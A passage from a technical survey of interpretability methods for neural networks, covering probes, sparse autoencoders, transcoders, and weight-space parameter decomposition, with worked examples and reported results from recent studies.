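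But a larger effect from a direction than from the whole component doesn't prove that the direction is irrelevant to the network's normal computation. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had an effect of 141%, compared with 124% for the whole residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues had separate evidence that the model uses that direction.

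## Probes and sparse dictionaries: finding features in activations

Ablation and patching test a neuron or direction that the researcher has already chosen. To find directions worth testing, researchers mainly use probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe looks for a property named in advance, such as whether a text is in French. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and the researcher then has to work out what each direction means.

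### Probing for a named property

To train a probe, a researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs, labels each input according to whether it has the property, and fits a simple classifier. The usual choice is logistic regression:

P(property present) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · a + b)))

Here a is the activation vector, and training sets the weights w and the bias b. The weights form a direction, and the probability rises as the activations move along it.

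A k-sparse probe is the same classifier with at most k nonzero weights, so it reads at most k neurons. For example, a 1-sparse probe with a weight of 2 and a bias of −4 gives a probability of 88% when the neuron's activation is 3 and 2% when it is 0.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used such probes to find out how many neurons a model needs to represent a property. Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 2,000 has about 1.3 billion sets of three. They first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the property. For probes that use only a few neurons, they searched these candidates with a method that can prove it has found the best set. For probes that use more, they repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, going from 256 neurons down to one.

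"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 yes-or-no properties, including capitalization, parts of speech, the programming language of a file and a person's occupation.

In the middle layers, a single neuron was often enough to identify the kind of text. One such neuron fires on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that keyword. Gurnee and colleagues call these context neurons and think they are probably monosemantic, but say this is extremely hard to prove because a neuron might also respond to something very rare.

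In the early layers, a single neuron could also pick out a compound word almost perfectly in the probe's test, even though these neurons respond to unrelated phrases too. A high score at k = 1 therefore shows only that a neuron separates the examples in the probe's dataset, not that it is dedicated to the property.

A property that a probe needs several neurons to detect is not necessarily in superposition either. A probe for athletes might need one neuron for footballers, another for baseball players and so on. We can recognize this case because only one of the neurons fires for each athlete. A probe for living female footballers might combine neurons for "living", "female" and "football". These neurons all fire together, as they would if the property were in superposition, so we can't distinguish the two cases by checking which neurons fire together.

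Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but this varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some simple properties of the text needed more neurons in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model might replace one neuron for capital letters with separate ones for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

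The choice of negative examples can also mislead. One neuron scored above 0.95 (out of 1) as a detector of scientific paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings. Suppose another neuron fires on every title token and on one in 500 other tokens. In a test with equal numbers of title and non-title tokens, 99.8% of its activations are on titles. In ordinary text where one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, the share falls to a third.

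### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb. The activations only have to identify the word, and the probe can memorize its label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed selectivity as a measure of how far a probe's accuracy reflects the representation rather than the probe's own ability to memorize. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model could not have learned random labels during its training, so the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control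 task.

They tested probes for parts of speech on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can memorize nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer.

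A probe's selectivity also depends on the model being probed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialized model replaced the trained one. So a model that makes words easy to identify can lower a probe's selectivity, however well it represents parts of speech. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language, since a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve most of it. Control tasks are still a useful warning about powerful probes, but a difference of a few points in selectivity doesn't mean much.

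Even a perfectly selective probe could find information that the network ignores. In the three-unit network from the previous section, unit 1 always equals the input x, so a probe would read x from it perfectly, even though the output doesn't depend on unit 1. In a more realistic example, from a study of chess models that Shi and colleagues review, probes on a randomly initialized model scored 0.89 at predicting whether castling was still allowed. Castling rights correlate with the move number and other surface details of the game's transcript, and even an untrained network passes these details along.

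Researchers have to intervene on the network to show that it uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues set their French neurons to zero and measured the loss on French text. Removing one neuron raised the loss by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, and hardly affected the loss on text in other languages. The neuron in the largest model still detects French well, but the model hardly depends on it. Other neurons may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the loss of the neuron.

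Subtracting the average activation on all inputs from the average on inputs with the property also gives a direction, without training a classifier. In a 2025 paper, Makelov and colleagues built a small dictionary from such differences for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They checked that rebuilding the activations from the dictionary preserved GPT-2's answers, that removing the dictionary's part of the activations disrupted them, and that editing a few entries had the same effect as patching in activations from another sentence. These tests give much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but building the dictionary required knowing in advance which properties the task depends on.

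### Learning a dictionary without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer. It takes an activation vector x, turns it into the activations f_i of a large number of units, and tries to rebuild x from them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the encoder, the decoder and the loss as

f_i = ReLU(u_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

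L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

Training sets the encoder directions u_i, the decoder directions d_i, and the biases b_i and c. The first term of the loss, averaged over many activation vectors, penalizes errors in reconstructing x. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes activity so that only a few units are active at once. Many papers call these units features, but the main dispute is whether they match the network's own features.

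The code that stores A, B and C along three directions in two dimensions shows why this could work. An autoencoder whose three units each read and write one of those directions would encode A's activation vector, (1, 0), as (1, 0, 0) and then reconstruct the original vector exactly. Each unit would represent one feature, even though both of the original coordinates mix several features.

The penalty leads training to make active units slightly too weak. With λ = 0.1, an exact reconstruction of A has a total loss of 0.1. If the unit's activation is 0.95 instead of 1, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, for a lower total of 0.0975. Later designs reduce this problem, for example by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the k most active units and sets the others to zero.

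In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors, and analyzed in detail a run with 4,096 units, eight per neuron. They concluded that a typical unit was interpretable and that together the units explained a substantial part of what the layer does. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the approach around the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

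Bricken and colleagues first tried to train language models without polysemantic neurons by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. This prevented superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example in which one neuron, either on or off, has to represent four equally common features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, that token is certain when the neuron is on, but three tokens are equally likely when it is off, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition.

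They also chose a simple encoder on purpose, because the more powerful search methods mentioned earlier might recover information that the network itself can't access. An encoder with one linear step and one ReLU can compute roughly what an MLP layer can.

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used the residual stream halfway through the model and trained three dictionaries:

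| Units | Share that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens | Remaining units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 units were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, deception or errors in code, and changing the activations of some of them changed the model's output in the expected way. This is good evidence that dictionaries can find meaningful directions in a large model, including ones nobody had thought to look for. But Shi and colleagues point out that the steering examples were selected from successes and their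 strengths were tuned by hand, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionary is incomplete.

As with any dictionary, these sizes are not counts of the model's features. "Gemma Scope", which introduced a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, says that many of their units probably overlap.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the next layer computes with them. Even with one dictionary before an MLP and another after it, the influence of a unit in the first on a unit in the second passes through all the MLP's neurons and changes with the input.

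A transcoder replaces the MLP itself. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but takes the MLP's input x and tries to predict the MLP's output y:

ŷ = c + Σ_i ReLU(u_i · x + b_i) d_i

Training penalizes the difference between y and ŷ, again while keeping few units active. Each unit now reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another back, like a neuron in a much wider and sparser MLP.

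This makes attribution between layers simpler. If unit i in one transcoder has an activation of z_i, its direct contribution to the input of unit j in a later transcoder is

z_i × (d_i · u_j)

The second factor comes from the weights alone, so it is the same for every input. If it is 0.5, an activation of 3 adds 1.5 to the later unit's input, and an activation of 1 adds 0.5.

The formula holds exactly for the transcoders but only approximately for the model they imitate. It also leaves out indirect effects through attention and doesn't show whether unit i brings unit j above its threshold. It is also unclear how much accuracy transcoders lose compared with autoencoders. According to Shi and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues found in 2024 that transcoders matched or outperformed autoencoders in GPT-2 and two Pythia models, while Gemma Scope found them strictly worse in Gemma 2 2B. Differences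 in how carefully each group tuned its methods might explain the disagreement.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one unit with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The network may distinguish these cases, as in the example of capital letters, but splitting can also lower the autoencoder's loss when there are no more features to find. Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2025 with artificial data that had only two features, each a cluster of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 units had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty strength they tried up to about 7.

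They found a similar pattern in GPT-2. In the sentences about Mary and John, the order of the names is a simple yes-or-no property, but an autoencoder spread it over at least ten units. Each unit was active on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Shi and colleagues found no study testing whether such units have different roles in the model.

Feature absorption is a more serious problem for attribution. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "is the word *short*", so the second never occurs without the first. Let their directions w₁ and w₂ be at right angles and have length 1. Two different dictionaries can then rebuild the activations exactly:

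| | One unit per feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 writes | w₁ | w₁ |
| Unit 2 writes | w₂ | w₁ + w₂ |
| Active on other words with S | Unit 1 | Unit 1 |
| Active on "short" | Units 1 and 2 | Unit 2 only |
| Total activity on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Training favours the second dictionary because it has less activity to penalize. The loss used by Templeton and colleagues also counts the length of the direction each unit writes, but the penalty on "short" still falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41). The features in this example aren't in superposition, so the problem comes entirely from the penalty.

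Chanin and colleagues, who derived this result in 2025, found such a case in Gemma-2-2B. A unit for words beginning with S matched a probe for that property fairly well, but did not activate on "short". A different unit, apparently for the word itself, carried the information about the first letter. Removing it lowered the score of the correct letter by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while no other unit had an effect above 0.5. Someone who tested only the S unit might have concluded that the model wasn't using the first letter of "short". The S unit's strongest examples would not have revealed the mistake, since they all begin with S.

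In their tests of first letters, absorption affected up to about 35% of cases, and it became more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Smaller dictionaries instead merge features that tend to occur together. One newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, requires smaller subsets of its units to rebuild the activations on their own. In one comparison, it reduced absorption of first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less of the variance. It does this by imposing a hierarchy from general to specific units, which the network itself might not have.

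### Different sizes and different seeds

Many dictionary units seem to be combinations of simpler concepts. If they were the network's basic features, dictionaries of different sizes should agree on them. Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 units. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 units, but combinations of about four of them explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 directions.

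The evidence is less damaging when the dictionaries differ only in their random starting weights, which are set by the seed. When Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 units from different seeds, 94% of the directions in the first had a close match in the second (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that units that reappear from run to run carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The other units have weak effects and respond mainly to rare surface patterns. Even these tend to fall in the same low-dimensional region in each run, so different dictionaries may represent the same information with different axes.

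Stability also depends on the training objective. Braun and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output, without rewarding accurate reconstruction of the activations, and found that different seeds gave different units. Before attributing a behaviour to a unit, researchers should therefore at least check that the unit reappears in another run.

### High scores without learned features

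Researchers usually check units with automated interpretability scores. A language model writes a description of a unit from examples, then uses the description to predict where the unit is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score means a dictionary has found something the network learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on the same models with random weights.

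In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the same token had no consistent representation.

A likely explanation is that language itself is sparse, since each word appears in only a small fraction of texts. A random network still sends the same word to similar activations, so an autoencoder can learn a unit for that word, and such a unit is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by counting the different tokens that activated each unit. Most units in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens, while units in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

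The trained and random dictionaries were therefore different, but the score didn't reflect the difference. The gap in scores was larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. Tests with known right answers can also distinguish the dictionaries. The chess study tested how well each dictionary identified facts about the board, such as which piece is on a given square. The best dictionaries for the trained model scored 0.48 on one measure and 0.85 on another, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 for the random model.

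Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the dictionary instead. In some runs they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. In others they froze the encoder, or let each decoder direction move only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or more. Shi and colleagues report these scores:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
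|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a named concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Frozen directions can score well on the first two tests because these depend only on when a unit fires, which the encoder can still learn if the decoder is frozen. Good scores from a frozen encoder are more surprising, but people also find patterns in random directions. In the BERT study described earlier, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated random directions. The annotators saw a pattern in 82% of these sets, compared with 80% for individual coordinates of the network and 14% for random sets of sentences.

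Training a dictionary may still help, despite these results. When Korznikov and colleagues let a probe read five units instead of one, the gap grew to between 3% and 8% of the trained dictionary's score. On the third test, both kinds of dictionary stayed near 0.5 at two other places in the models, so those scores were uninformative. In the task about Mary and John, a dictionary with frozen directions was markedly worse at controlling the answer. High scores on the usual tests are therefore weak evidence for the learned directions, and tests of precise control seem more demanding.

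### Comparisons with probes and with neurons

For a property that someone can name and label, a plain probe usually works better than a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested four conditions in which dictionary units might help a probe: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on dictionary units did better on some datasets, but ordinary logistic regression on the activations was better on average in all four conditions. Adding the dictionary-based probes to a collection of other probes didn't reliably help.

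Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Five methods trained on small labelled datasets detected the concepts better than autoencoder units did, and prompting was the best way to make the models write about a concept. For the smaller model, however, they had to use an autoencoder trained on a different version of the model. In the chess study, linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures, so the activations contained most of the information that the dictionaries missed.

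These comparisons favour probes partly because a probe is trained on labels for the exact property being tested. Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. No study that Shi and colleagues review measures the size of dictionaries' advantage in that situation, which is a significant gap in the case for them.

People seem to find dictionary units easier to understand than neurons, at least in image classifiers. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on ResNet50 and VGG16, with 481 participants in total. Participants looked at the images that most strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary unit, and had to recognize the common pattern in new images. They did better with dictionary units throughout, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 only when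 participants saw dictionary units, which suggests that ResNet50's neurons are more mixed.

Participants had to apply the pattern to new images, so a vague label would not have been enough. But the experiments tested whether strong activations share a visible pattern, not whether the network uses it. They also don't settle the question for language models, where recent work has made neurons a stronger alternative.

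### How far each method reaches

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that a researcher might make about a feature:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain some information about the feature |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of readout recovers its value to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's actual direction |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activations |
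| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

Evidence for one level does not necessarily support the levels below it. For example, a reconstruction could preserve the model's behaviour without any unit matching a real feature.

A probe alone supports level 1, or level 2 if its accuracy is high enough. A linear probe's failure doesn't show that a feature is absent, since a nonlinear readout might recover it. Ablating the neurons that a probe picks out can provide evidence for level 5, as with the French neuron in the smallest Pythia model.

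Dictionaries are meant to reach level 3, but nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers test dictionaries on artificial data, where the directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues built such data from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained dictionaries of 3,200 units on it. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions, while another design recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as is probably true of language, recovery ranged from 7% to 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's units match the true directions.

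Researchers test level 4 by putting the reconstruction back into the model. A reconstruction can be accurate overall but inaccurate in the parts that affect the model's output. In one autoencoder, Braun and colleagues found 593 units clustered around a single high-variance direction, even though replacing the activation's value along that direction after the first token barely changed the output. An autoencoder trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used only two units for that direction.

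The parts of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can also be important. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that about 100 dictionary units accounted for most of a small Pythia model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement tests, but they had to include the reconstruction errors as extra parts of the explanation. Without the errors in the residual stream, the model performed far worse.

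Steering Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge unit and similar ones supports level 5 for those interventions. This level requires a unit to fire when its feature is present, as well as to have the right direction. In artificial data, Bal (2026) found that two of 22 units with nearly correct directions never fired when their feature was present. In a poorly trained dictionary, up to 17 never did.

Transcoders come closest to level 6, because they describe a computation that can be followed from input to output. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for an 18-layer model, using transcoders whose units can write to several layers at once. On any prompt, the replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because it adds back whatever the transcoders got wrong. About 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by the strength of each path, passed through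 these corrections. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, so it can't explain why the original attended to one word instead of another. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

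## Splitting the weights themselves into components

Probes and dictionaries both start from activations, which reflect both the text a network is reading and what the network does with it. This is probably why dictionaries found readable units even in networks with random weights. The weights are the same on every input and hold what the network learned in training, so some researchers try to split them into parts that each carry out one mechanism.

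Splitting the weights also has a practical advantage over training a transcoder, which imitates an MLP with a wider and sparser network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a replacement may compute things the original MLP could not, and that it doesn't show which of the original weights to change. If the components are pieces of the weights, any selection of them adds up to weights that an engineer could load into the original model.

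### What a good split has to do

Write all the network's weights as one long vector θ. A parameter decomposition is a sum

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

where each θ_c is a parameter component, a vector as long as θ. One component can have nonzero entries in several layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of the fact that the sky is blue. A network might store it across many neurons in different layers, and it could still be a single component.

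There are endless ways to write θ as a sum. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one with these properties:

- Few components are necessary on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.
- Removing the other components, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.

To state the last condition exactly, let f(x | θ) be the network's output on input x, and let g_c(x) be the importance of component c on that input, from 0 to 1. Then

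f(x | m₁θ₁ + … + m_Cθ_C) ≈ f(x | θ)

should hold for every choice of multipliers m_c between g_c(x) and 1. A component with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.

Requiring this for every combination rules out splits that act as a lookup table. One could invent a separate component for each training example, designed to reproduce the network's output on that example alone, and add one more so that the components sum to the original weights. Each input would then need only one component, but the components would not reflect how the network works. The condition excludes this split because switching on the components for other examples would ruin the output. It also ensures that components that cancel each other are counted as important. If one raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves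 the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

The simplicity condition is necessary because otherwise the whole network could count as one component.

### Dividing a small matrix

Recent methods split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices of the form u vᵀ, whose entry in row a and column b is u[a]v[b]. Multiplying such a matrix by an activation vector x gives (v · x) u, so the output lies along u and depends only on the component of x along v.

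Take the matrix W with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), and split it into two components:

u₁ = (3, 1), v₁ = (1, 1)

u₂ = (1, 2), v₂ = (1, −1)

| Entry of W | Value | From component 1 | From component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Top right | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom right | −1 | 1 | −2 |

On the input (1, 1), component 1 produces the whole output, (6, 2), because v₂ · x is 0. On (1, −1), component 2 produces the whole output, (2, 4). Every weight is used in both computations, but we can now say how much of it belongs to each component. The top left weight, for example, gets 3 from component 1 and 1 from component 2.

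W is also the sum of (4, 3)(1, 0)ᵀ and (2, −1)(0, 1)ᵀ, which separates its two columns. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) each need both components of this split. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, each would need only one component of this split but both components of the split in the table. Parameter decomposition therefore needs data to determine the best split, even though the weights it decomposes are the same for every input.

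A matrix that acts on features in superposition may need more components than it has rows or columns. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, can't produce that many, so researchers can't rely on it alone.

### From toy networks to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues published the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, adds up the k components with the highest estimates, and runs the network with that sum as its weights. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network matches the original's output and all the components add up to the original weights. A penalty on each component's rank keeps the components simple.

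They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, it found one component for each feature in superposition. In a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, it found one component per function, and in a deeper version it found components that spanned several layers. The 100-function result is weaker evidence than it first appeared, because Bhagat and colleagues later traced that network's advantage to leakage between its inputs.

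*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called the first method impractical because it took too much computation and was sensitive to training settings. Each component was as large as the network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The method also checked only one combination of removals, taking out every component outside the top k.

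The stochastic version, from June 2025, fixed these problems with three changes. First, it split each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. In a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers, compared with about 590,000 for the full matrix. Second, it replaced the gradient estimates with a second network that learns to predict each subcomponent's importance on each input. Third, it tested removals at random, scaling each subcomponent by a multiplier drawn uniformly from the range its importance allows.

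### Removing the worst combination

Random removals can miss harmful combinations. Suppose 100 subcomponents are supposedly unimportant, and removing each one shifts a score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. If we remove a random fraction of each, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.3. If we instead completely remove only the 50 whose removal lowers the score, it falls by 5.

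The adversarial version, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026, therefore also searches for the most damaging multipliers during training and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. In one example, their model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". When they removed the subcomponents that write the second attention layer's output at that position, the probability fell to 0.015. But when they first reduced the model to the subcomponents it seemed to need for this prediction, removing those same attention subcomponents left the probability near 1. Under adversarial multipliers it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result. So a small set of subcomponents can be sufficient when everything else is off and still be misleading about what the full model relies on.

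The other main addition is a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important. Being rank-one doesn't guarantee that a subcomponent does only one thing, because two mechanisms that write the same direction add up to another rank-one matrix:

u vᵀ + u v′ᵀ = u (v + v′)ᵀ

If two mechanisms are each important on 100 tokens, with no overlap, merging them into one subcomponent leaves the total count at 200. The new penalty multiplies a subcomponent's count n by log₂(1 + n), up to a constant factor. This gives about 1,530 for the merged subcomponent and 1,332 for two separate ones, so training favours keeping them separate. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of merging in practice. Some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along v or against it, much like a neuron that represents one thing when its activation is positive and another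 when it is negative.

### What the method found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-block transformer with 28 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices. Training used only 9,972 of these, and on average 205 were important at each token.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different selections of subcomponents. The last column gives the share of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

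| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random multipliers | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The percentages look worse than the losses because most of the training compute went into small improvements near the end. Even so, a model that keeps only the important subcomponents is clearly worse than the original, so the omitted ones must contribute to the original's performance.

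Resistance to adversarial removal was limited. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers and 40.2 after 320 steps. Shilov and colleagues counted 0.7 as a substantial change when they removed groups of neurons, so by that standard even the 20-step search changed the predictions substantially.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete resistance may be too strict, because an adversary can exploit interference between features. In the example of three directions 120° apart, suppose a matrix connects A to A′, B to B′ and C to C′. When only A is active, the readout of A′ is 3/2. Removing the component for B lowers it to 5/4, and removing the component for C too lowers it to 1, although neither component has anything to do with A. In a large network, many such effects could add up. They suggest requiring resistance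 only to removals that someone might want to make, but they have no precise standard for how much resistance is enough.

They also compared the subcomponents with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For the same number of active parts, the subcomponents raised the loss less under three ways of counting parts. But they had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When both had the same training objective, the advantage disappeared, although the transcoders did worse whenever the test differed from their training.

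The subcomponents had a clearer advantage in avoiding feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 were always active at least once per million tokens after training. The transcoders used more units whenever more were available. Splitting a subcomponent into narrow copies doesn't help because the random and adversarial multipliers would switch on several copies at once and make the output too large.

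In a test of the subcomponents' interpretability, a language model was given several inputs on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder units, as long as importances below 0.1 were counted as zero.

The attention results suggest that attention heads can be the wrong unit for attribution. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, and earlier researchers would have called it a "previous token head". But in the decomposition, a pair of subcomponents produces this behaviour across several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the other subcomponents of the same kind had little effect.

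Editing the weights was less successful. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues also admit that they chose an easy case.

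### Decomposing only the relevant part

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the amount of computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen text. Running an existing method on that text alone would leave the components underdetermined. For example, if (1, 1) is the only input to the small matrix W, a component that reads (2, 0) and writes (3, 1) gives the correct output, (6, 2), just as component 1 does. But on (1, −1), it still outputs (6, 2), while component 1 outputs zero. Removing the alternative component would therefore disturb inputs unrelated to the chosen text.

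The July 2026 method trains on ordinary text as well as the chosen text. Each weight matrix has a catch-all component, which holds whatever the subcomponents don't. The catch-all stays on for ordinary text, but the adversary can remove it on the chosen text, so the subcomponents have to account for that text by themselves.

They first extracted the part of the four-block model that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of these alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tested.

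They then moved to a 12-block model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, and chose two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that completion and changed other predictions very little. They also swapped the write directions between two pairs of subcomponents, the only pairs they tried, and the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The swap's success is strong evidence that they had found the right weights, because the training had rewarded only removal, not rewiring. But short memorized phrases are probably much easier to isolate than general knowledge.

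These methods can still miss redundant mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the output, training can keep one and leave the other unseen in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with two copies of the same mechanism, and their method missed many of the duplicated parts. They found preliminary signs of the same failure in the CSS decomposition. Someone who wants to erase every copy of a fact can't yet rely on these methods to find them all.

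### Splitting one neuron without running the model

The methods so far need many runs of the model. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a single neuron's weight vector using only the model's weights. Comparing the weight vector with the vector the model uses to score each token gives a number for every token in the vocabulary. ROTATE looks for directions that have a large effect on a few tokens and almost none on the rest.

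It measures this with kurtosis, here with 3 subtracted so that a normal distribution scores zero. Suppose a direction raises half a percent of tokens by 1, lowers another half a percent by 1, and leaves the others at zero. Its kurtosis is 1/0.01 − 3 = 97. A vector that combines two such directions, each affecting different tokens, affects 2% of tokens and has a kurtosis of 47. Searching for higher kurtosis can therefore separate the two directions.

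To find a direction v close to a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE minimizes

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

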